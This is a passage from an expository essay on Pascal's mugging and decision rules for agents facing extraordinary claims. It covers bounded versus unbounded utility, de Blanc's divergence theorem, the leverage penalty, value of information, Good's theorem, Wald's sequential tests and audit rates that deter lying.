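Yudkowsky returned to the problem six years later in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), where the stranger promises to save lives instead. Suppose first that he offers to save a googol lives (10^100, or about 2^332). If the program for a world containing such a stranger takes more than 332 bits, its prior is below 2^−332 and the expected number of lives saved is less than one. It seems safe to assume the program is that long, since it has to include the physics of the stranger's universe and a mind with a reason to make the offer.

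Suppose he offers to save a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros. To offset this number in the same way, the program would have to be about 3 × 10^100 bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But anyone can write a googolplex in a few characters, so promising one adds very little to the program's length.

For illustration, let the stranger's story take 1,000 bits and the number he names another 30. The prior is then 2^−1030, or about 10^−310.

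| Lives promised | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| A million | 10^−304 |
| A googol (10^100) | 10^−210 |
| 10^1000 | 10^690 |
| A googolplex | 10^(10^100 − 310), which is still roughly a googolplex |

Yudkowsky's 2007 post used an even larger number, with a mugger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion 3s in it. A short program can compute any of these numbers, given enough time.

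*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. Pascal says there is about one chance in ten quadrillion that the stranger can and will keep any promise he makes. The stranger then asks for a wallet worth one happy day and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky thinks this version misses the point, because he would give such a stranger less than one chance in 10^18, and the bargain would fail. Bostrom's Pascal makes an avoidable mistake by committing to a probability before he hears the promise.

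In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), Pascal is more careful. He sets the chance of receiving x promised days at 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so every offer is worth less than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the stranger will promise n days with probability 1/2^n. The stranger's boss then arrives and says that 2^n colleagues are silently making the same promise. This cancels the 1/2^n, so each large value of n adds nearly a millionth of a day to the expected total, which is infinite because n has no upper limit. Pascal gives the boss's story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite sum divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite. He can fix this by making his probabilities fall exponentially with x. The stranger calls this ad hoc, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

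Many people reply that the stranger might do the opposite of what he says, so the possibilities cancel out. Hiller and Hasan defend a version of this reply, in which Pascal can discount the offer if refusing it might bring him many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. Yudkowsky objects that there is no reason for such possibilities to balance exactly. The stranger's words are at least slight evidence about what he will do, and if they make "save" more probable than "kill" by one part in 10^1000, that difference is still enough to determine the decision when a googolplex lives are at stake. An agent could assume that the possibilities balance perfectly, but that assumption would not come from its probabilities.

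### De Blanc's theorem

The agent has this problem even if no stranger ever speaks to it, because its hypotheses already include worlds in which any small act affects a googolplex people. Solomonoff's prior works for prediction because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so long programs add very little to the total probability. Utilities have no such limit, so a long program can still add a great deal to an act's expected utility.

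In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the sum can fail completely. His agent submits whole numbers to an unknown environment, which answers each with another whole number, and its utility depends on the answer. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the answers it has seen so far.
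2. Some computable rule gives, for each program that computes such a function, a positive number no greater than that function's probability. A prior based on program length meets this condition, because a program of L bits guarantees its hypothesis a weight of at least about 2^−L.
3. The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

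Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is undefined. Write k for that input, p(f) for the probability of function f, and U for utility. The theorem says that this series does not converge:

Σ p(f) × U(f(k))

The proof uses B(n), a relative of the busy beaver numbers, defined as the largest answer that any of the first n programs gives to k. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a record, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that repeats all the known answers and then gives k an answer whose utility is at least B(n) in size. The construction is mechanical, so the second condition puts a computable lower bound on the probabilities of these hypotheses. B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, so the series has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more and cannot converge.

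Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because the theorem holds after any finite number of observations. The theorem also gives the agent no reason to pay the stranger, because paying and refusing both have undefined expected utilities and the agent can't rank them. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility that depends on everything it perceives. If a computable procedure can find perceptions that guarantee as much utility as we like, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If the same is also true of losses, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

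De Blanc lists four possible ways to keep the agent's expected utility from diverging. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, although its expected utility might still diverge. He compares his assumption that the agent cares only about its perceptions to supposing that a person cares only about perceiving their family and friends. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or it could have an uncomputable utility function. For example, if utility were the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions, it would be unbounded but have a finite expectation. He says the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function.

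### Should the stakes lower the probability?

An agent could also keep an unbounded utility function and assign lower prior probabilities to claims that promise enormous stakes. This seems to conflict with Arbital's point that a claim's consequences don't affect its prior.

Robin Hanson's answer, as Yudkowsky reports it, is that the improbable part of the stranger's story is your own position in it. A world can contain a googolplex people, but very few of them can each decide what happens to all the others. Suppose that a world has N people and that m of them each determine the fate of X others. Suppose also that at most ten people share responsibility for any such decision, and that at most ten such decisions settle any one person's fate. If we add up everyone whose fate each of the m people determines, we count nobody more than 100 times:

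m × X ≤ 100 × N, so m / N ≤ 100 / X

A person chosen at random therefore has at most a 100/X chance of being in that position. With this prior, called the *leverage penalty*, the promise is worth at most 100 expected lives before any evidence, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

Arbital's point still holds, because the penalty comes from how few people can be in such a position, not from how much the outcome matters. A lottery with ten million tickets will usually have a winner, but any one ticket holder is unlikely to be that person.

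The penalty also allows people to learn that they are important. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived will determine the fate of about 10^80 future centuries of life. The prior probability of being one of those humans would be about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Looking around your room can provide this evidence, because the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second and hardly any of those future people would see what you see. If there are also many simulations of rooms like yours, the evidence is weaker and your expected influence is smaller.

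The counting argument assumes a finite population. In an infinite world, the fractions may have no definite value. The argument also counts people, so it doesn't penalize the offer from Bostrom's mugger, who promises every happy day to Pascal himself and affects nobody else. To cover this case, an agent would have to count days or moments of life instead. The claim that one evening determines the next 10^18 days would then get a similar penalty.

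A speed prior would have a related effect, because simulating X people takes at least X steps. *Pascal's Mugging* considers penalising programs for time or memory, but Yudkowsky calls this a hack and raises the same worry about a painted sky.

### A hole in the sky

"Muggle" in Yudkowsky's title is the Harry Potter books' word for a person without magic. In the story, a man tells the stranger that his chance of being able to help a googolplex people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky with blue fire and displays an enormous image of himself, while people in the next street scream. The man now believes that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but he still refuses to pay because he remains certain that no googolplex lives depend on his five dollars.

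No evidence could change the man's mind about that, because he would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of it. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of experience could never favour any claim by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, or about 3 × 10^26 bits. (He assumes a million bits a second, each with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, which by my arithmetic gives only about 10^17 bits.) Long before the evidence was strong enough, the man would have to conclude that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance into a false memory of it.

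A few days later, a colleague shows the same man simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. He calculates that our descendants could use dark energy to run a googolplex lives, and that people alive today could prevent this by destroying civilisation. The equations would therefore give people on Earth too much influence, so he rejects them. The penalty was meant to apply to his own position, but it has made him reject a well-supported theory of physics.

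Yudkowsky then noticed that the man could behave more sensibly without changing his beliefs. Suppose the stranger promises to save X lives, where X is again a googolplex, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if he is telling the truth. The man's probability for the promise rises from 1/X to a billion divided by X. That is still negligible, but multiplied by X lives it gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. The man therefore pays, even though he still says that the stranger is almost certainly lying. He would pay just as readily if the stranger had promised many more lives, because only the strength of the evidence affects the result.

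This version responds to evidence, and Yudkowsky considered programming it. But he was uneasy that someone could watch the sky split open and then pay the money while claiming to be practically certain it would do no good.

The leverage penalty also can't be the whole prior. If an unsupported promise of X lives has a probability of exactly 1/X, it is worth one expected life, and five dollars is a bargain. The man could offer a penny for X/500 lives and expect to save one life that way as well. Every possible promise would add another expected life, so the sum would diverge again. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalties for complexity and leverage. For a hypothesis h with a program of K(h) bits, in which the agent's act saves X(h) lives:

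prior of h ≈ 2^−K(h) / X(h)

expected lives from h ≈ [2^−K(h) / X(h)] × X(h) = 2^−K(h)

The weights 2^−K(h) add up to at most 1, so the expected number of lives over all hypotheses is finite. For the stranger's 1,030-bit story, the expected number of lives is 2^−1030 before he provides any evidence. Suppose five dollars given to an ordinary charity would save a thousandth of a life, or about 2^−10. The agent should then pay the stranger only after seeing about 1,020 bits of evidence for his story, and the hole in the sky provided 30.

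This is close to a programmable form of the maxim, because the evidence needed now depends on the complexity of the story rather than the size of the promise. The evidence must still distinguish the story from its rivals, such as hallucination or a powerful stranger who is lying. Yudkowsky also asks whether any real state of affairs could match these probabilities. His best suggestion is a collection of universes in which simpler ones have a larger share of reality, and each universe divides its share among everything in it. He says he is confused about what this would mean.

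### When the impossible seems to happen

Yudkowsky thinks he would react differently to the hole in the sky. He would stop calculating, ask whether his prior had been wrong, and listen to the stranger's account of how to estimate probabilities. He wants an AI to do something similar when it gets strong evidence for a scenario to which it gave an absurdly low probability. It should re-examine both the prior and the apparent strength of the evidence before it updates.

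There is good reason for this. An agent with the right error model should see evidence that favours a false claim by ten billion to one at most once in ten billion tries. Suppose it sees such evidence for a claim to which it gave a prior of 10^−100, and there was a one-in-a-million chance that it had miscalculated and the prior should have been one in 1,000. Then the chance that it made this mistake and the claim is true is one in a billion, at least ten times the chance that the claim is false and the evidence is a fluke.

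But the stranger can use this reasoning before he has done anything. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, he asks the man whether he would believe him if he saw the hole in the sky. If the man says yes, his present probability can't be anywhere near one in a googolplex, because no experience could raise a probability that low to the point of belief. By Bayes' theorem, the man should pay now.

The man refuses and accepts that his beliefs are inconsistent. He compares himself to someone who gives a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then sees a lemma that obviously leads to it and raises the probability to 91%. The lemma always followed from the axioms, but a finite mind had not yet worked that out. The man says the stranger must likewise actually show him the evidence, because only then will he learn whether he had reasoned badly about the prior.

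The stranger also asks whether the man could make a googolplex such statements and be wrong only once. The man admits he could not, but replies that his fallibility can't set a minimum probability for every claim. If each claim had a probability of at least 10^−20, an agent could consider no more than 10^20 mutually exclusive claims before the total exceeded 1, and the stranger can name more numbers than that.

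Yudkowsky calls the reconsideration step "formally a tad underspecified", which seems an understatement. A programmer would have to decide how surprising the evidence must be to trigger the step, and how the agent should calculate the new prior. If the agent can foresee that it might adopt a higher prior, it has a reason to include that possibility in its current prior. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability that the leverage penalty is a mistake. Without the penalty, the story's prior was 10^−310, so the probability that the penalty is wrong and the story is true is 10^−319. A googolplex multiplied by 10^−319 is still roughly a googolplex, so the agent pays at once. The step protects the agent only if something prevents it from averaging over its own possible mistakes, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how to program that.

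### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky, whose exchange with Helm had prompted the LessWrong thread, proposed a different adjustment in 2011. He starts with a prior over how much good his own actions do, based on experience. His example is a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose that somebody estimates the value of an action at X units, but the estimate is so rough that its own standard deviation is also X. Combining the two by Bayes' theorem gives:

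adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

The adjustment reduces estimates of 1, 10, and 1,000 to 0.5, about 0.1, and about 0.001, respectively. A bigger promise with equally poor support is therefore worth less. If somebody has measured the value precisely, with a standard deviation of one unit, the adjustment only halves it.

This prior is *light-tailed*, which means here that the probability of an enormous effect falls much faster than the effect grows. We could read the maxim as a rule to use such a prior, but it is hard to decide how light the tail should be. If the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one life saved, then saving a million lives is a million standard deviations from the mean, and raising that claim to even odds would take about 720 billion bits of evidence. Someone who had developed a successful vaccine could never provide that much, because there is a small chance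 of fraud or a shared mistake in the trials.

Karnofsky also allowed a log-normal prior, which puts the bell curve on the logarithm of the effect. If the median action saves one life and each standard deviation multiplies the effect by ten, a claim to save at least a million lives needs only about 30 bits of evidence. This is much more reasonable, but a claim to save a googolplex lives would still need about 7 × 10^199 bits. The man in the alley would not believe the stranger even after the sky opened, and he would refuse to pay because the expected number of lives saved would stay close to zero. Under the leverage penalty, the evidence could at least affect what he did.

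Experience is also a questionable guide to claims about other universes. Most people have found that their actions have modest effects, but their experience doesn't include offers from someone outside the universe.

### Timid, reckless or inconsistent

An agent may also face a gamble whose probabilities are not in doubt, and then changing its prior won't help it decide what to do. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.9% of 99.9%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working,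 and dies that night.

Each trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three faults. A *reckless* theory would give up any certain good for a chance, however small, of a large enough one. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a slight increase in risk, no matter how much larger the prize. A *non-transitive* theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

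Bounded utility lets an agent refuse the stranger's offer, but it also makes the agent timid. Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of nB/(n + B), where B is 10^15. Saving a million lives is worth almost exactly a million, and saving a googolplex lives is worth just under 10^15, so the stranger's offer at odds of 10^−310 is worth almost nothing. But the agent would rather save 10^17 lives for certain than have a 98% chance of saving 10^20, because the utilities of both outcomes are close to the limit of 10^15.

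Beckstead and Thomas find that if the limit applies to the total value of the world, and distant galaxies were full of happy people long ago, the total may already be so near the limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens might choose an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone if it isn't, because an extra benefit would barely count in a world whose past was good. A limit on badness is even harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad when there have already been many.

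An agent can reduce some of these problems by applying the limit only to the effects of its own acts, although it then has to decide which effects count as its own. For anyone building an agent, bounded utility still has a strong advantage, because it guarantees finite expected utilities under any prior. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, Hutter's theoretical reward-maximising agent with a universal prior, to other utility functions. They require these functions to be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t at time t, so it always does better by waiting one more step. If the possible actions and observations at each step are finite in number,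 a continuous utility function is automatically bounded, so these agents avoid de Blanc's problem.

Another approach is to ignore every outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. In a lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below that threshold, so the agent would ignore every result. Which outcomes the agent ignores also depends on how finely it divides them. Ten years of happy life could count as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as a huge number of slightly different outcomes that each fall below the threshold. Small risks can add up, too. If a car journey has a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash, an agent that judges each trip separately will never wear a seat belt, although the risk over 50,000 trips is about 0.5%.

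Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the most extreme outcomes at each end of a gamble, except to break ties. The repaired rule handles the lottery, but it treats creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold as no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The agent also remains reckless above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite prize.

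The remaining possibility is to accept recklessness. A reckless agent would prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. It also has trouble with the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each outcome contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. After playing one such game, the agent will want to exchange its winnings for a second game, whatever it has won, even though the two games were equally good before it started.

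In practice, an agent that is nearly certain such claims are false will avoid most of these gambles, but the mugger can make his case without claiming magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks a customer in a quiet pub to buy him a pint, and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, which everyday actions have some tiny chance of affecting. The leverage penalty does little to protect the customer, who already has overwhelming evidence that he lives early in human history. The customer can reasonably ask why buying the pint should help the future more than it harms it, but the mugger needs only a very small difference between the two.

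A programmer who can't decide among these rules might let the agent average over them by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this makes the agent reckless if it gives any probability to a reckless theory. Suppose an agent has 99% confidence in bounded utility and 1% in unbounded utility, with both measured in lives. The 1% weight only divides a googolplex by 100, which makes no practical difference, so the agent still gives the stranger his five dollars.

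## Can a rule for when to investigate take the maxim's place?

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter who defended the maxim also said that deciding how much effort to spend investigating a claim belongs to decision theory. If so, a programmer could skip defining "extraordinary" and instead give the agent a rule for choosing whether to act on a claim, ignore it or test it first. Such a rule is easiest to work out when the stakes are finite and known, as they are for most claims outside Pascal's mugging.

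### When to act on a claim

Suppose that acting on a false claim costs C and ignoring a true one costs B. Acting is the better choice when:

P(H | E) × B > P(not-H | E) × C, or posterior odds > C / B

C/B is the *loss ratio*. A wasted journey to Sam's house cost 5 units and a missed turkey dinner cost 10, so the loss ratio was one half and the break-even probability was one third. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so in logarithms the rule becomes:

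bits of evidence needed = log₂(prior odds against the claim) + log₂(loss ratio)

The table applies this to four claims, with invented but plausible figures for the last three. A negative total means the agent should act without more evidence.

| Claim | Odds against it | Loss ratio | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is roasting a turkey | 99 to 1 (6.6 bits) | 1/2 (−1 bit) | 5.6 bits |
| There is a deer in the road | 10,000 to 1 (13.3 bits) | 1/1,000 (−10 bits) | 3.3 bits |
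| The seller owns this house | 1 to 999 (−10 bits) | 40 (5.3 bits) | −4.6 bits |
| This parachute is properly packed | 1 to 999 (−10 bits) | 1 million (20 bits) | 10 bits |

Everyday use of the maxim doesn't separate the two terms. The claim that a parachute is properly packed is ordinary, but a skydiver needs more evidence for it than a driver needs for the deer. XiXiDu defines a claim as extraordinary if acting on it would be too risky, which covers only the second term. The "impact" column in Lyons's table of physics discoveries also belongs in the second term. So does Wagenmakers's caution about publishing the honeybee study, so he and Shiffrin may have agreed about the bees themselves.

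The same calculation gives a meaning to "beyond reasonable doubt". Dale quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who found that judges asked to put a number on the phrase usually choose a probability between 0.75 and 0.95. Those thresholds imply that a wrongful conviction is 3 to 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Dale objects that the harm from each error varies by crime, so a juror who uses one threshold for every trial will not produce the best results for society. An agent has the same problem if its programmer gives it one threshold for every claim.

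### When to check first

The formula seems to give the wrong advice for the house in the table, which is based on Arbital's San Francisco example. Suppose the house costs $2 million, one seller in 1,000 is a fraud, and walking away from an honest seller would cost the buyer $50,000 in wasted time and a worse house. The odds that the seller is honest are 999 to 1, far above the loss ratio of 40, so buying is better than walking away. But the buyer can also have somebody check the title. A one-in-1,000 risk of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $2,000. A reliable check removes that risk, so the buyer should pay for one if it costs $500. The same risk on a $200 bicycle is an expected loss of 20 cents, which is too little to justify checking the title.

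The $2,000 is the check's *value of information*, the amount by which an agent's expected utility rises if it can make an inquiry before it acts. For an inquiry with possible results e and a set of possible acts a:

value of information = Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

Each maximum is over the acts, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a after result e. The agent should investigate when this value exceeds the utility it gives up to make the inquiry, so an ordinary claim can deserve a strong check.

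### Good's theorem

The value of information can't be negative for an agent that satisfies the usual assumptions of decision theory. The statistician I. J. Good, whose method Jaynes used to find his prior for telepathy, published a short proof in 1967. It compares two quantities:

deciding after the result: Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e)

deciding now: max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

An agent that waits for the result can choose a different act for each possible result, while an agent that decides now has to choose a single act to cover them all. The agent that waits can still choose the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

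Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back well before Good. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why somebody betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less evidence was also correct. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. She showed that, over a long series of bets, a better-informed gambler's expected gains are at least as large as a less informed one's. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence the agent is not certain of, such as a reading from a blurred dial.

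The theorem is easier to see on a graph of each act's expected utility against the probability of the claim. Each act is a straight line, and the agent always takes the highest one, so its best expected utility forms a curve that never bends downwards. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) describes a piece of information as a spread of possible posteriors whose average is the prior. Because of the curve's shape, its average height at the posteriors is at least its height at the prior, and the difference is the value of the information.

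Where the curve is straight, a small spread gains nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) applies this to insurance. Someone whose risk is too low to make a policy worth buying doesn't benefit from a slightly better estimate of that risk, because they still won't buy.

The theorem has conditions that matter for an agent that deals with people. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three: the agent's acts must not affect the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its present and future choices must be consistent, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that when someone acquires information, others' responses can leave people worse off. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, found that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise probabilities. That is awkward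 for a programmer who can say only that a claim's prior is between one in a million and one in a thousand.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. If she first reads a summary that names the villain, the novel is spoiled and she has to settle for the biography. In another example, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose if you had no evidence about them, and puts a dollar in that one. If you choose without reading anything, you get the dollar. If you first read a friend's note that is 90% reliable about where the dollar is, you follow it and expect only 90 cents.

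Wheeler describes the traditional reply, that apparent exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning, which the agent only has to identify and weigh against the benefit of a better choice. This works well for the novel, where the drawback is losing the suspense. It is less convincing for the boxes, where reading the note does harm only by changing what you do. The theorem's conditions usually hold when an agent tests a claim about a machine or a planet, because the machine or planet behaves the same whether or not anyone is looking.

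### A ten-billion-dollar device

Suppose an inventor offers a device that would be worth $10 billion if it works. The prior probability that it works is one in 100,000, and adopting a fake would cost $10 million. An available test passes 99% of working devices and 0.1% of fakes.

Without the test, adopting the device has an expected gain of $100,000 and an expected loss of almost $10 million, so the agent should refuse. With the test, the agent can adopt the device only if it passes:

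expected gain from real devices: 0.00001 × 0.99 × $10 billion = $99,000

expected loss from fakes that pass: 0.99999 × 0.001 × $10 million ≈ $10,000

The test is therefore worth about $89,000, and the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

Now suppose the device passes. The likelihood ratio is 990, or about ten bits, so the odds rise from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. The device is still more than 99% likely to be a fake. But the odds are now almost ten times the loss ratio, which is $10 million divided by $10 billion, or one in 1,000. If the agent has to decide at once, it should adopt the device, with an expected gain of about $88 million. A person who reads the maxim as a standard for belief would refuse, because nobody should believe a claim that is 99% likely to be false.

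The test's value depends on the prior in a way that the maxim does not suggest:

| Prior probability that the device works | Value of one test |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $89,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $980,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | $8.9 million |
| 1 in 10 | 0 |

The test is most valuable at a prior probability near one in 1,000, where the agent is almost undecided about what to *do*, rather than at one half, where it would be undecided about what is true. The test is worthless at one in ten, because the agent would adopt the device even after a failure, and at one in a million, because it would refuse the device even after a pass. Under the maxim, a claim needs more evidence the more extraordinary it is, but the value of information eventually falls to zero, and the agent should then stop asking for evidence that this test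 can't supply.

### Deciding when to stop testing

After the device passes the first test, a second test whose errors are independent of the first's is worth about $8.9 million, a hundred times as much as the first. An agent that adopted the device as soon as the odds exceeded the loss ratio would miss this, because adopting can be better than refusing but worse than testing again.

After two passes, the probability that the device works is about 91%. A third test on its own is worth nothing, because even a failure would only lower the probability to about 9%, and the agent would still adopt the device. But the agent should keep testing, because it still has a 9% risk of wasting $10 million, and three failures in a row would make it refuse. A plan to test until the device passes once or fails three times is worth about $914,000 and needs only about 1.2 tests on average.

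Posner's own work contains a similar trap. Dale reports that Posner considered a civil trial in which the odds that X shot Y are 1 to 10 and a new witness's testimony has a likelihood ratio of 8. The testimony would raise the odds to only 1 to 1.25, still too low for a verdict against X, so Posner concluded that it would have no value. That is correct if the trial ends there. But a second, independent witness whose testimony has the same likelihood ratio would raise the odds to 6.4 to 1, which neither witness could do alone.

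During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a procedure for deciding when to stop testing, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The US Navy had been comparing designs for a projectile by firing a fixed number of rounds, and a captain complained that an experienced officer could often see the answer long before the last round. In Wald's test, the experimenter updates the likelihood ratio after every observation. The experimenter accepts the first hypothesis if the ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise makes another observation.

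Wald's test can need far fewer observations than a test of fixed length. Suppose that a coin is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and the experimenter accepts a 1% risk of error in each case. A test with a fixed number of tosses needs about 75. Wald's test stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 99 or 1/99, which takes roughly 35 tosses on average whichever hypothesis is true. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

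The guarantee covers only two fully specified hypotheses. If the coin actually lands heads 63% of the time, the evidence doesn't tend towards either limit, and after about 80 tosses the test accepts one of the two hypotheses even though both are false. For the same reason, an agent that used the test to compare telepathy with chance would report telepathy when the truth was fraud.

To choose the limits, an agent also needs the stakes and the cost of each test. Let V(p) be the value of the agent's best plan when the claim has probability p, and let c be the cost of a test. Then:

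V(p) = the largest of 0, p × B − (1 − p) × C, and −c + E[V(p′)]

These are the values of ignoring the claim, acting on it, and testing it again. E[V(p′)] is the expected value of the best plan after the next result, where p′ is the new probability. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a rough guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side.

If each test of the device costs $20,000, the best plan is to refuse a device that fails its first test and adopt one that passes its first three. If the results are mixed, the agent should usually test again. This plan is worth about $79,000 after costs, compared with $69,000 for a plan that allows only one test. A device that passes three times is 99.99% likely to work, so an agent with cheap, independent tests will usually believe in the devices it adopts. It should act on a 1% probability only when it can't test again, or when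 another test would cost more than $8.9 million, including any loss from the delay.

### Acting without believing

Some people will find it strange to adopt a device they think is probably fake. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether their subject concerns what to do or what to conclude. Henry Kyburg observes in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities* that the founders of the Bayesian approach, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who founded a rival one, all saw their work as a theory of rational behaviour. The main exception was Ronald Fisher, who thought subjective beliefs were irrelevant to science and had little respect for statistical decision theory.

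An agent does not have to take sides, because it can store a probability and choose its actions separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, many Bayesians treat whether a probability is high enough for outright belief as a secondary question, and some would drop the question. The agent can then truthfully report that the device is 99% likely to be a fake and still recommend adopting it.

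When people want a plain yes or no, the agent can treat its answer as another act with its own loss ratio. Dale describes a result by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who gives an agent a reward R for believing something true and a penalty W for believing something false. The agent gets the best expected score if it believes whatever has a probability above W/(R + W). A scientist who wants 99% certainty before calling a claim established therefore treats a false belief as 99 times as bad as a true one is good. This cutoff is the maxim's threshold for belief, and setting it is a choice about values that evidence can't settle.

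Scientists often act on results they don't believe. If the OPERA team had waited to believe its own result before publishing, the outside help it wanted would have come too late to be useful.

### Claimants who may lie

So far the claims have come from nature or from an inventor whose honesty doesn't depend on what the agent does. But people often decide whether to lie by considering how likely they are to be caught. Suppose that a successful lie gains g, a detected one costs f, and the agent audits each claim with probability q. An audit always reveals the truth. Lying doesn't pay if:

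(1 − q) × g − q × f ≤ 0, or q ≥ g / (g + f)

For example, an employee who can gain $200 with a false expense claim, and would lose $1,800 if caught, has no reason to lie if the employer audits at least 10% of claims. The formula does not include the claim's prior probability, so a claim for a $200 camel ride needs the same audit rate as one for a $200 taxi ride.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a related economic problem, in which a firm knows how much its project has earned but an outside investor can find out only through a costly audit. If audits have to follow fixed rules, the best contract is like a bond. The firm owes a fixed sum, and the investor audits it whenever it reports that it can't pay, and never otherwise. Insurance with a deductible has the same form, because the insured person bears small losses without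 making a claim and has to prove large ones. In both cases, the reports that get checked are reports of bad results, which a liar would benefit from making.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. In his example, the project has two possible results and the investor audits reports of the bad one. Reducing the audit rate slightly below 100% saves money and still leaves the firm with no reason to lie. He called this a major criticism of the fixed rules in the rest of his paper. He also noted that if penalties have no upper limit, the audit rate can be as close to zero as we like, but not exactly zero. With a penalty of $1 million for the false $200 claim, our formula gives an audit rate of about one in 5,000.

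Harsh penalties are less attractive when audits can make mistakes, which Townsend's model rules out. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest employee 1% of the time, one in 500,000 honest claims for a taxi fare will lead to a million-dollar penalty.

The audit rule also conflicts with deciding each case by its value of information. If the audits deter every liar, every claim the agent receives is true, and it would learn nothing from another audit. An agent that considered one claim at a time would then stop auditing to save money, and people would start lying again. To prevent this, the agent has to set the audit rate in advance and keep to it. Good's theorem doesn't help here, because the agent's policy affects which claims people make.

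Deterring fraud can sometimes replace a good deal of evidence. Suppose that of every 100,000 devices inventors offer, one works, 99,000 are frauds and 999 are honest mistakes. Requiring a deposit large enough to deter the frauds would leave only 1,000 devices and raise the prior that each one works from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which is equivalent to almost seven bits of evidence. The deposit would not filter out honest mistakes, though, and it would not have exposed OPERA's loose cable.

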